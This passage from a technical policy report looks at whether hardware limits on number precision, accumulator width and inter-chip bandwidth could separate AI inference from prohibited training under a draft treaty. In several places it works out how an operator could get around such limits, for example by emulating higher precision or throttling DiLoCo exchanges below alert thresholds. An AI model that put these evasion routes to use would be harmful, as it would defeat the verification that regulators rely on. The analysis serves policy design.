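NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion weights, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion, 55 billion of which are used per token. To estimate how much 4-bit arithmetic raised the larger model's loss, NVIDIA took copies at three points in the run and continued training them in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. On average, the original's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This may understate the effect, because the copies had also been trained in 4 bits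 until then.

In the larger run, precision still mattered when adding up the output layer's gradients. NVIDIA had reduced it from FP32 to BF16 to speed up communication, and training diverged at around 8 trillion tokens. Two extra parts of the model, which predicted tokens further ahead, were contributing small gradients to this layer, and BF16 lost them. NVIDIA went back to an earlier copy of the model, restored FP32 and continued. Training diverged again at around 16 trillion tokens, for reasons NVIDIA couldn't determine. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help that time, so the 4-bit arithmetic probably wasn't what kept the problem going.

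*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended 4-bit formats to attention and the optimizer state. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten recipes on one model, and the best kept the model's last four blocks in BF16. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) trained with 8-bit integers that shared a scale within each small block of values. This format gave almost the same results as BF16 and a slightly lower loss than a comparable FP8 format.

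| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | two smaller models | about 1 trillion each | under 0.25% |
| 8-bit integers, *INT v.s. FP* | 1 and 3 billion | 100 and 200 billion | almost none |
| NVFP4, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then just over 1.5% (against FP8) |
| NVFP4, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% (estimate) |
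| FP4, *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% |
| FP4, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 6.53% |

The integer results weaken one reason the first TPU was unsuitable for training, because shared scales let different blocks of integers cover very different ranges. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a whole model of about 1 billion weights that its developers pre-trained with 8-bit integers so that others could reproduce the run exactly. One drawback was that its loss slowly drifted away from that of a BF16 version.

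Closing a small gap in loss can take many more training tokens. In NVIDIA's comparison on an 8-billion-weight model, the loss was about 2.5% above BF16 with MXFP4 and 1.5% above with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If closing the remaining 1.5% gap took extra tokens at the same rate, NVFP4 would need about 60% more to match BF16. But NVIDIA's GB200 does four times as many operations a second in FP4 as in BF16, so the 4-bit run could still finish sooner.

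### Building precise products from coarse ones

The FP8 and integer results suggest that a treaty limiting chips to 8-bit multipliers would hardly slow training. A 4-bit limit would be a problem for the layers that are sensitive to precision, but software can combine several low-precision multiplications into a precise one.

The principle is the same as in long multiplication. Someone who can only multiply two-digit numbers can still work out 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting each number into two parts:

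(12 × 56) × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

The Ozaki scheme, first proposed in 2012, does this with whole matrices. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) explains the steps. Software splits each matrix into slices that contain a few digits of every entry. The chip multiplies every slice of the first matrix by every slice of the second, and the software adds the results with the right weights. Researchers use the scheme mainly to get 64-bit precision (FP64), which scientific computing needs, from chips designed for AI.

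FP4 seemed too coarse for this until Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues found a way in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026). Doubling the FP4 values gives the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and their negatives. Every whole number is one of these plus a multiple of 13, so software can write any whole number in base 13 using only these values as digits. For example, 5, which is not on the list, is 13 − 8, and 100 is 8 × 13 − 4.

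An 8-bit integer takes three of these digits, so an exact product takes 3 × 3 = 9 multiplications in FP4. The 24 significant bits of FP32 take 7 digits and 49 multiplications, and the 53 bits of FP64 take 15 digits and 225 multiplications. A second version of the scheme needs 75 multiplications for FP64. It computes the answer's remainders after division by 19 different numbers, then reconstructs the answer from them.

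Hayashi and colleagues tested the method on an NVIDIA workstation chip. For matrices 16,384 numbers wide, the second version reached 15.3 trillion FP64 operations a second, eight times the speed of the chip's own FP64 circuits but less than 1% of its nominal FP4 speed. Preparing the numbers added about 13% to the time for these matrices and 50% for matrices a quarter as wide. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) found that the scheme can use about three times as much memory as an ordinary FP64 multiplication, because it has to store the slices.

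Training needs much less precision than this. Suppose an operator trains 85% of the layers in FP4 and emulates 8-bit integers for the other 15%, using nine FP4 multiplications for each 8-bit one. If training every layer in FP4 takes one unit of time, this takes 0.85 + 0.15 × 9 = 2.2 units. A chip without the limit could train the sensitive layers in FP8 at half the speed of FP4, which takes 1.15 units in total, or in BF16 at a quarter of the speed, which takes 1.45. The chip-hour multiplier is between 1.5 and 1.9. Emulating attention as well raises it to at most about 2 for sequences of 8,192 tokens, not counting the time spent splitting the numbers.

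At Ansari's pace of growth, a 4-bit limit would delay a developer by about six months but wouldn't stop them.

### Could a narrow accumulator stop training?

These methods depend on wide accumulators. Hayashi and colleagues use digits no larger than 8, so each product is at most 64. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, so an FP32 accumulator can add up 262,144 of these products exactly. With a narrower accumulator, software has to move the partial sums out more often, as DeepSeek's did.

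This becomes slow when the general-purpose units can't keep up with the matrix units. According to Mukunoki's figures for NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the matrix units are 125 times as fast in FP4 as the general-purpose units are in FP32. If each partial sum takes one FP32 addition, the general-purpose units become the bottleneck when they receive a partial sum more often than once every 125 products.

| Precision of the accumulator, not counting the sign | Largest products it can add exactly | Slowdown from moving partial sums |
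|---|---|---|
| 24 bits, as in FP32 | 262,144 | none |
| 14 bits, as on the H800 | 256 | none |
| 11 bits, as in FP16 | 32 | 4 times |
| 8 bits | 4 | 31 times |

The operator could also split the digits into single bits. The product of two bits is at most 1, so an 8-bit accumulator could add 255 of them. That would take 16 multiplications for each pair of digits but reduce the slowdown from 31 times to about 16 times. Training may also tolerate some error in its sums, as DeepSeek's did, which would reduce the slowdown further.

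Mukunoki calculated how many multiplications the scheme needs to build FP64 products from FP8 with different accumulators. With FP32 accumulators, it needs 121 for sums of up to 65,536 products. With FP16 accumulators, it needs 324 for sums of 128 products and 2,809 for sums of 1,024. The scheme can't work with FP16 accumulators for sums of 4,096, because the accumulator has no room left for the digits. Splitting long sums into short blocks avoids this limit if another circuit can add up the blocks.

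An accumulator of around 8 bits could therefore make training much slower. It would also cause errors or the same slowdown in inference on an ordinary model, so it is a useful barrier to training only if models can be adapted to the narrow accumulator for inference.

Some networks can run with narrower accumulators. *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (2023) limits a network's weights during training so that no input can produce a sum too large for the accumulator. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) fine-tunes existing models instead. With this method, a version of the language model BERT kept almost the same scores on a question-answering test. The method also worked on Llama 2 7B.

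Chip designers have a reason to want narrower accumulators, which can save power and area. *A2Q+* (2024) cites a design with very small multipliers, in which 32-bit accumulation used nearly 75% of the power and 90% of the area of the arithmetic circuits. An 8-bit accumulator cut the power to a quarter and the area to a fifth. But the risk of overflow rises exponentially as the accumulator gets narrower, and overflow can ruin a model's accuracy.

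A treaty would still place a considerable burden on honest users, because someone would have to adapt every model on ordinary hardware before the restricted chips could run it. A limit on the weights also doesn't protect attention's comparisons between tokens, which don't use stored weights. Llama 2 7B is much smaller than the models a large data center would serve, so its results are weak evidence that a leading model would work with an 8-bit accumulator.

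The designer would also have to stop operators from adding the partial sums elsewhere. Removing the chip's other wide adders could damage inference, because normalization and softmax use them to sum thousands of numbers. Even without those adders, software can add wide numbers in narrow pieces, carrying from one piece to the next, as Hayashi and colleagues did for 128-bit arithmetic using 32-bit integers. This is slower, so the barrier depends on the speed of the chip's other circuits as well as the width of its accumulators.

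### Training is adopting the formats of inference

The difference in precision between training and inference is shrinking quickly. DeepSeek trained a leading model in FP8 in 2024. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model mostly in FP4 in 2025, and had done the same with a 550-billion-weight model by mid-2026. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the penalty for using FP4 shrank as training runs grew, although its trend comes from models with at most 324 million weights.

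Training still needs higher precision in some places. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared recipes on up to 1 trillion tokens and found that some weaknesses appeared only late in training, so short tests may make pure 4-bit training look safer than it is. It also found that the differences between some recipes disappeared once the last 15% of the network was in BF16. But the parts that need 16 or 32 bits account for a small share of the arithmetic.

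Chip designs are moving toward number formats that suit both training and inference. Integer units were once the clearest sign of an inference chip, but Mukunoki reports that NVIDIA's GB300 does 8-bit integer operations at about a thirtieth of the speed of FP8, which suits both uses. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, handle scales for small blocks of numbers, produce sums in FP32, and can round stochastically when converting to FP4. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4 and measured its serving speed in that format, so the same 4-bit circuits do most of the arithmetic in both training and serving.

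## What training must send between chips

Training and inference now share many number formats, but they differ in what chips must send one another. When a copy of a model is split across several chips, those chips must exchange data mid-calculation in both training and inference, but only training also combines gradients across copies. If training needs fast links between copies and inference doesn't, slow links there would hinder only training.

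### Splitting a model and copying it

Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of training slides, lists five ways to divide the work:

- Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix, so several chips work on the same layer at once.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips.
- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.
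- Sequence parallelism divides a long text among chips.
- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to process.

Operators use tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism for both training and inference, because all three split a model that is too big for one chip across several. A company serving many users also runs several copies of its model, but those copies don't need to exchange data.

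Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links. If eight chips share the 70-billion-weight example model this way, each chip computes only part of the sum for each of a token's 8,192 numbers. The chips must add these partial sums together twice in each layer, after attention and after the feedforward part. Over 80 layers, each chip sends about 4.6 MB per token. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can process prompts at about 23,000 tokens a second, so each would send roughly 105 GB/s. Pipeline parallelism needs much less bandwidth, because a chip only passes on the token's 8,192 numbers (16 KB) when the token moves to the next group of layers.

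Expert parallelism sends data in every mixture-of-experts layer, and a delay in one layer holds up all the later ones. NVIDIA therefore keeps both expert and tensor traffic inside a rack, where each chip has 1.8 TB/s of link bandwidth. Gradients leave the rack over links of 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s) per chip, or 100 GB/s. Google has used a similar arrangement, called *multicluster training*, on a larger scale. According to Lockwood, the company put one copy of a model in each superpod (a large group of TPUs) and used data parallelism between superpods, some of them in different data centers.

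The traffic that only training needs therefore already crosses the slower links, which would also be the easiest ones to restrict.

### The size of the gradient traffic

The usual way to combine gradients is called an all-reduce, because every copy ends up with the sum of all the gradients. In a ring all-reduce, n copies form a ring, and each divides its G bytes of gradients into n equal pieces. Every copy sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on. After n − 1 rounds, each copy has the complete sum for one piece. The copies then need another n − 1 rounds to pass the finished pieces around the ring. Each copy sends G/n bytes per round, so in total it sends:

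2(n − 1) × G/n = 2G(n − 1)/n

With many copies of the model, each copy sends nearly twice the size of the gradients per step and receives as much. The example model has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes each, so each copy sends about 280 GB per step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 28 GB/s in each direction.

The chips in a copy share this load, so with 64 chips per copy, each sends only 0.44 GB/s on average, a tiny fraction of what NVIDIA's links can carry. Operators still want fast links because the gradients become available during the backward pass and the chips may have to wait for the exchange to finish before the next step, so one slow link can delay every copy.

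A copy that serves users sends and receives only a few bytes per token. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) compare training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB, so a copy training with ten-second steps would send and receive about 270 GB/s in total. For inference, they assume 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 MB/s, almost 200,000 times less. They acknowledge that their estimates are rough, but even a large error would leave a very large gap.

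### Why inference needs fast links too

This comparison covers only traffic between complete copies of the model. A single copy of a large mixture-of-experts model may fill dozens of chips, which all need fast links to one another.

Many operators also use separate machines for prefill and decoding, so the prefill machine must send the KV cache to the decoding machine. For the example model, an H100 at 40% of peak speed processes about 2,900 prompt tokens a second, and each token adds 0.33 MB to the cache. The chip would have to send about 0.9 GB/s, twice as much as the average chip in the training example.

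A bandwidth limit that stopped gradients would thus also stop KV caches if it were placed between the prefill and decoding machines. The operator can avoid this by keeping both machines in the same fast group. A cache only has to reach the machine that will continue the conversation, whereas gradients from every copy of the model have to reach every other copy. The best place for a limit is therefore on the links between complete serving systems, although each group has to be large enough to hold one.

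### DiLoCo

The 28 GB/s figure assumes that the copies combine their gradients after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets them train separately for many steps between exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own text for H steps, usually with AdamW (a variant of Adam), and doesn't communicate with the others.
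3. Each group subtracts its new weights from its starting weights, which gives the accumulated change from all H steps.
4. The groups average these changes. With M groups, starting weights θ and new weights θₘ in group m, the average is Δ = (1/M) Σ(θ − θₘ).
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. All the groups continue from the result.

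The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from θ, which is the same as averaging the groups' weights. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, so changes that point in the same direction from one round to the next add up. This produces much better models than plain averaging.

The exchange is as large as before but happens only once every H steps. With H = 100 and ten-second steps, the example model's groups would each send 280 GB every 1,000 seconds, an average of 2.2 Gb/s. A larger H reduces traffic further, but the groups' copies of the model diverge more as they train on different text, so averaging their changes gives a worse update.

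The basic method also leaves the chips idle during the exchange. On a link of exactly 2.2 Gb/s, the groups would train for 1,000 seconds and then communicate for another 1,000 seconds, which gives a chip-hour multiplier of 2.

### Sending the changes in the background

Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this waiting. It divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the links carry small, frequent transfers instead of one large one. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update when it arrives a few steps later. This short delay has little effect on model quality.

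Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's 2026 version, removes the need for every group to keep pace with the slowest. The groups send fragments to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. The program can update a fragment after receiving it from just one group, but waits briefly for others if there is time. Groups that have processed more text have more influence on the update. A group that breaks down can copy the current state from another group and rejoin.

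In Google's experiments, the model had 24 fragments, and the groups exchanged one fragment per step. A fragment of the example model would take 5.8 GB at two bytes per number. With ten-second steps, each group would need about 4.7 Gb/s in each direction, instead of 224 Gb/s with the ring all-reduce.

Google trained a 5-billion-weight model on 1 trillion tokens with eight separate groups and compared it with ordinary data-parallel training. The model trained with separate groups averaged 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% for ordinary training, and 58.8% on image tests, against 58.7%. The two methods also gave about the same results in smaller runs on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. These comparisons are good evidence because the models and amounts of text matched.

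*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In simulations of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for data-parallel training.

Google's main motive was to keep training when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, with more than one chip failure per minute across the system, 88% of the available time went to useful work under the new method. The figure for data-parallel training was 58%, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to improve low-communication training, and those improvements would also help an operator get around a limit on links.

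### Compressing the exchange

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent, and SparseLoCo also makes them smaller. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet.

After 30 local steps, each group divides its accumulated changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and uses 12 more bits to record the number's position in the block. A block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits that 4,096 numbers take in FP32.

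Each group keeps whatever it didn't send, including the rounding error, multiplies it by 0.95 and adds it to the next round's changes. If a weight moves slightly but consistently in one direction, its changes will eventually add up to enough to be sent. ECO carries rounding errors forward in a similar way when training without master weights.

Some methods instead change which chips communicate. *SPICE* (2026) found that when links are slow, sending fewer numbers to more partners works better than sending more numbers to fewer partners. Methods that train without a backward pass can exchange only random seeds and scores.

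Covenant-72B has the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads as the example model. Up to 20 participants trained it at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Software tested whether each contribution reduced the model's error before accepting it. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time training.

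Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of 500 megabits a second (Mb/s) for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, but these are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At 896 bits per block, a participant's changes come to about 2 GB. Uploading them at 110 Mb/s would take 143 seconds, and downloading the changes from 19 others at 500 Mb/s would take another ten minutes. The actual links were probably faster. But even with 12 minutes of communication per round, the chips would train for 62% of the time, a multiplier of only 1.6.

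The 94.5% figure also doesn't measure how well the chips used their training time. Thirty steps in 20 minutes works out to about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, roughly a quarter of a B200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Well-run data centers often reach 40% of peak. Some of the gap may come from the software or the small number of chips in each group rather than from the slow links.

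### The largest runs and how good the models are

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model from 2024, used DiLoCo with 8-bit exchanges on up to 112 H100s. Its groups trained for about 38 minutes and then communicated for 8.3 minutes. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model, used a different compressed optimizer that communicates after every step. Lidin and colleagues tested both against Covenant-72B and three models from ordinary clusters. In the table, ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects. All scores are percentages.

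| Model | Links | Weights | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
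| LLM360 K2 | cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, which has four choices per question. Covenant-72B did far better, roughly matching the two large cluster-trained models with fewer training tokens than either, though it trails them on HellaSwag. As Lidin and colleagues point out, this isn't a controlled comparison. Covenant-72B was trained on different text, including a final portion of higher-quality material, and better text can hide losses from a less efficient training method. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is well behind current models. The scores show that a 72-billion-weight model can be trained properly this way, but Google's smaller comparisons better indicate how much quality is lost.

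*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports that its system can pre-train a model with 107 billion weights over a 1 Gb/s network. Lidin and colleagues nevertheless call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run over the internet in both model size and computation.

Pre-training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half the draft treaty's threshold for banning a run. Meta's 405-billion-weight model took more than 70 times as many. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the gap between earlier internet runs and centralized training at a factor of 1,000. Covenant-72B took only about 1.6 times as many operations as Consilience, one of the runs Epoch AI counted, so it hardly narrowed that gap.

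Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, partly because its organizers relied on volunteers, whom they rewarded through a blockchain. A state with tens of thousands of chips in separate groups would have far more computing power and could probably arrange better links between them. But nobody has shown that these methods still work well at the scale of the largest models.

### A full copy in every group

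DiLoCo reduces the traffic between groups but not the memory each group needs. Every group runs ordinary training steps on the whole model, so it must hold the full training state, which takes 1,120 GB for the example model, not counting activations. The starting weights and the outer optimizer's momentum need space too, though Google keeps these in ordinary server memory.

SparseLoCo stores another number per weight to record the changes that each group hasn't sent yet. A server with eight B200s has about 1.4 TB of HBM, and the training state of a 72-billion-weight model leaves little of it free. Lidin and colleagues therefore divided all this data among the eight chips. They kept the unsent changes in host memory during training, then swapped them with the optimizer state to communicate.

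A group's memory therefore limits the size of the model it can train. Lucid Computing's example rack serves a model of 6 trillion weights, whose training state would take 48 to 96 TB. The rack has only 30.5 TB, including host memory, so it couldn't act as a DiLoCo group for that model, however many similar racks took part. It could act as one for a model of around 1 trillion weights, and together the racks could train that model on a very large amount of text.

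*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a way to save memory when training mixture-of-experts models by giving each machine only some of the experts to train. This also cuts communication by up to a third compared with earlier decentralized methods. The method trained a 2-billion-weight model on 16 separate 48 GB GPUs connected over the internet, with results comparable to centralized training. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights and started from an existing dense model.

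### Splitting one model across slow links

Pipeline parallelism can remove the need for each group to hold a full copy of the model, if the links between groups can carry the activations. Each group holds only a few layers and their training state. During the forward pass, it sends activations to the next group, and during the backward pass it sends back gradients for the activations it received.

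Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion weights and a hidden width of about 4,000. The activations for one sequence of 4,000 tokens take 67 MB in FP32. Sending them to the next group takes about 5 seconds at 100 Mb/s, compared with 5.6 milliseconds on a data center network. If the model's 32 layers were all in separate places, a forward pass would take about 3 minutes at 100 Mb/s.

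Larger models are easier to split this way. If a model's hidden width doubles, each token's activations take twice as much space, but a layer does about four times as much arithmetic on them, so the links have more time to carry each byte. Giving each group more layers also helps because the group does more work before it sends anything.

Suppose eight groups of two H100s each hold ten layers of the example model. At 40% of peak speed, a group would process about 16,000 tokens a second in training. It would have to send about 2 Gb/s of activations forward and about 2 Gb/s of gradients back. A group with more chips would process more tokens a second and need proportionally faster links.

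Internet machines are also unreliable, and one failure stops an ordinary pipeline. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* traces its solution to SWARM, a 2023 method in which several machines hold the same layers. A machine that finishes a batch can send the activations to any available machine with the next layers. Faster machines can do more of the work, and training can continue when a machine drops out.

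SWARM needs a second kind of exchange, because machines with the same layers also have to keep their weights similar. Agora, Pluralis's system, compresses both kinds. Its layers are designed so that activations and their gradients always lie in a small subspace, which lets a machine represent them with far fewer numbers. This cuts the traffic between successive groups of layers by a factor of 100, which would reduce the 2 Gb/s in the example to about 20 Mb/s. Machines with the same layers average a small part of their weights at a time, in the background.

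Pluralis used Agora to train an 8-billion-weight model on 532 billion tokens, finishing in May 2026. According to *Agora* (2026), the model has 32 layers split into seven stages. During the run, Pluralis reported 4.27 tokens a second for each trillion operations a second of computing power, against 6.74 for eight H100s in one place, so the H100s processed about 1.6 times as many tokens with the same computing power. Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the run's computing power at that point, so little came from volunteers.

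The full multiplier could be higher, because keeping activations in a small subspace restricts what the layers can pass on, and the model may need more training text to become as good as a conventional one. Checking this would require comparing the final loss of 2.41 with that of a conventional model of the same size trained on the same text.

In September 2026, Pluralis trained a 13-billion-weight model on 62 billion tokens, but only to test an improved system. The largest models trained over the internet so far have used DiLoCo-style methods, in which every group holds a full copy of the model.

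## Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

Low-communication training has cut the bandwidth needed between copies of a model from hundreds of gigabits a second to a few. Serving text to users takes far less, so a cap set just above what inference needs could still hinder training. Several researchers have proposed such a cap, though their limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

### From export rules to treaties

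The idea grew out of US export controls. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its limits on selling AI chips abroad in a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, and asked for technical solutions that might justify exempting some chips. One reply, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Request for Comments*, recommended a pilot program. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues took up the same question in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper from the research organization RAND. They proposed the Fixed Set, a small group of chips with fast links to one another that the buyer can't easily connect to other chips.

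The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the 2023 rule also dropped interconnect bandwidth from the criteria for deciding which chips to control. A chip with slow ports is bad at both training and serving large models, whereas a Fixed Set would keep its fast links and limit only which chips they connect. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among possible conditions for exporting chips, but warns that some of its proposals may take years to develop securely.

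Scher and Thiergart adapted the Fixed Set for chips that are already in data centers. They suggest pods of about 128 chips, with links of 400 Gb/s or more inside each pod and only 1 Mb/s to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing anyone's code, weights or data. The goal is to make a large training run take about 100 times as long as it would with fast links everywhere. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and expect development to take less than two years.

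The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows the treaty's technical body to restrict bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data center, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. It doesn't specify a bandwidth limit for this purpose. The draft also uses bandwidth to decide which chips need monitoring, counting machines as one cluster if the links between them total more than 25 Gb/s. Low-communication training can run on much less bandwidth, but the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they share a site or if operators have networked them to work together.

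Another clause would restrict research into distributed training methods that could let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The restriction would help keep a bandwidth cap from going out of date, although open-source versions of DiLoCo already exist.

### How Scher and Thiergart arrived at 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart started from Meta's 405-billion-weight model. Its gradients take up about 812 GB, and a training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod of 128 H100s would have to send and receive 131 GB/s.

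The estimate for inference is based on Meta's report that 16 chips could process about 5,000 prompt tokens a second, which scales up to 40,000 for a pod. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any of the model's 128,000 possible tokens, so a pod needs about 85 kB/s, 1.5 million times less than for training.

Low-communication methods shrink this gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that these methods could make exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, so a pod would send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 125 kB/s, or 1 Mb/s, would slow these exchanges by a factor of about 100 and still exceed the 85 kB/s that inference needs.

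Scher and Thiergart assume that low-communication training cuts traffic 10,000 times, which is more than anyone has shown at this scale. SparseLoCo cut the traffic for Covenant-72B about 2,200 times, compared with exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step. But with the assumed saving, training needs only about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference. If better methods cut traffic another 10 times, the same cap would slow training by only about 10 times. A regulator could then tighten the cap only if operators compressed their text, and Scher and Thiergart think they could compress it quite heavily.

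They also considered splitting one model among 128 pods, each holding some of the layers. If every token had 5,000 activations of 16 bits each, a 1 Mb/s link would carry 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the activations 100 times would raise this to 1,250, whereas Meta's run processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

### Where the limit could go

A designer could build the limit into the chips by permanently wiring a few of them together and leaving out fast ports for any others. Nobody would have to watch the cables, but an operator couldn't enlarge the group later to serve a bigger model.

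The limit could also go in a network card. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of each tray, a drawer in the rack that holds a few chips. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, chips in different trays also have direct links that bypass the network card. A limit in the card would not affect those links, but it would slow traffic that leaves the rack, including gradients. Because the card runs software, the operator must not be able to reprogram it to remove the limit.

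Lucid Computing would instead put the limit at the rack's uplink, its connection to the rest of the data center. A device called a traffic shaper would hold back data whenever the rack exceeded its allowance. It only has to measure how much data passes, so the data can stay encrypted. If two countries don't trust each other's equipment, each can supply its own shaper, with the two connected in series. An inspector would have one connection to check for every 72 chips, but would also have to make sure the rack had no other connections.

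### A prototype on four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported testing the idea on two rented machines connected by 100 Gb/s Ethernet, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips. A program on each machine recorded network traffic every 15 seconds, and the graphs showed five-minute averages.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B or a small mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
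| Training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | below 1 MB/s, and less than images |
| Generating text with Llama 2 70B | about 10 kB/s |

The ordinary training runs divided the weights between the machines, as ZeRO's third stage does, so the link carried weights as well as gradients. Generating text needed roughly 200,000 times less bandwidth than these runs. The exact ratio depends on how busy the text server is, but a gap would remain even if the server were much busier. Generating video used less bandwidth than generating images because each clip took so long to produce.

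Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend an alert when traffic exceeds 1 MB/s or totals more than 2 GB in an hour. They also say an enforced cap of 1 MB/s would keep prohibited training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. This is plausible for the ordinary runs, which would have to send their data at no more than 1/2,000 of the usual speed. But the experiments measured traffic on an uncapped link and didn't test training under the cap.

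The DiLoCo test therefore checked whether an alert could detect the exchanges between machines. The machines trained separately for 500 steps between exchanges, which reduced the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still ran at more than 100 times the alert's threshold of 1 MB/s, so they triggered it.

An operator who knew about the alert could send the data more slowly. Suppose each machine trains an 8-billion-weight model on batches of 262,144 tokens. At 40% of their peak speed, two A100s would take about 50 seconds per step, or seven hours for 500 steps. At 4 bits per weight, the changes take up 4 GB. Sending them over the seven hours takes only 0.16 MB/s, or about 0.6 GB an hour, which is below both alerts. An enforced cap of 1 MB/s wouldn't delay this training either. The model might turn out somewhat worse, since Scher and Thiergart cite a test on a 1.1-billion-weight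 model in which exchanging changes every 500 steps gave worse results than every 125.

A cap of 1 MB/s is loose for two A100s because they compute slowly. It would be much tighter for a rack of modern chips, and might be too tight for the rack's honest users. The image test handled one request every two seconds, which suggests about 1.4 MB per image. At that size, 1 MB/s allows fewer than one image a second, however many chips generate them. A cap therefore has to depend on the group's computing power and the work it does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also recommend tailoring limits to the workload.

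They acknowledge many other weaknesses. The monitoring program runs on the operator's own machines, so an average developer could fake its reports. It watches only the main network card and the connections inside each machine, and it can miss short bursts between samples. All the tested models fit on one or two chips, whereas a commercial service may spread one model over dozens and reuse KV caches. The tests didn't cover adapters, reinforcement learning or non-AI work such as weather simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin still consider the approach promising and have published their code so that others can try to defeat it.

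### Loading a model through a slow link

Even an honest operator has to load the model's weights into the pod. The table compares loading the weights with one low-communication exchange for the 70-billion-weight example model, assuming 4 bits per weight.

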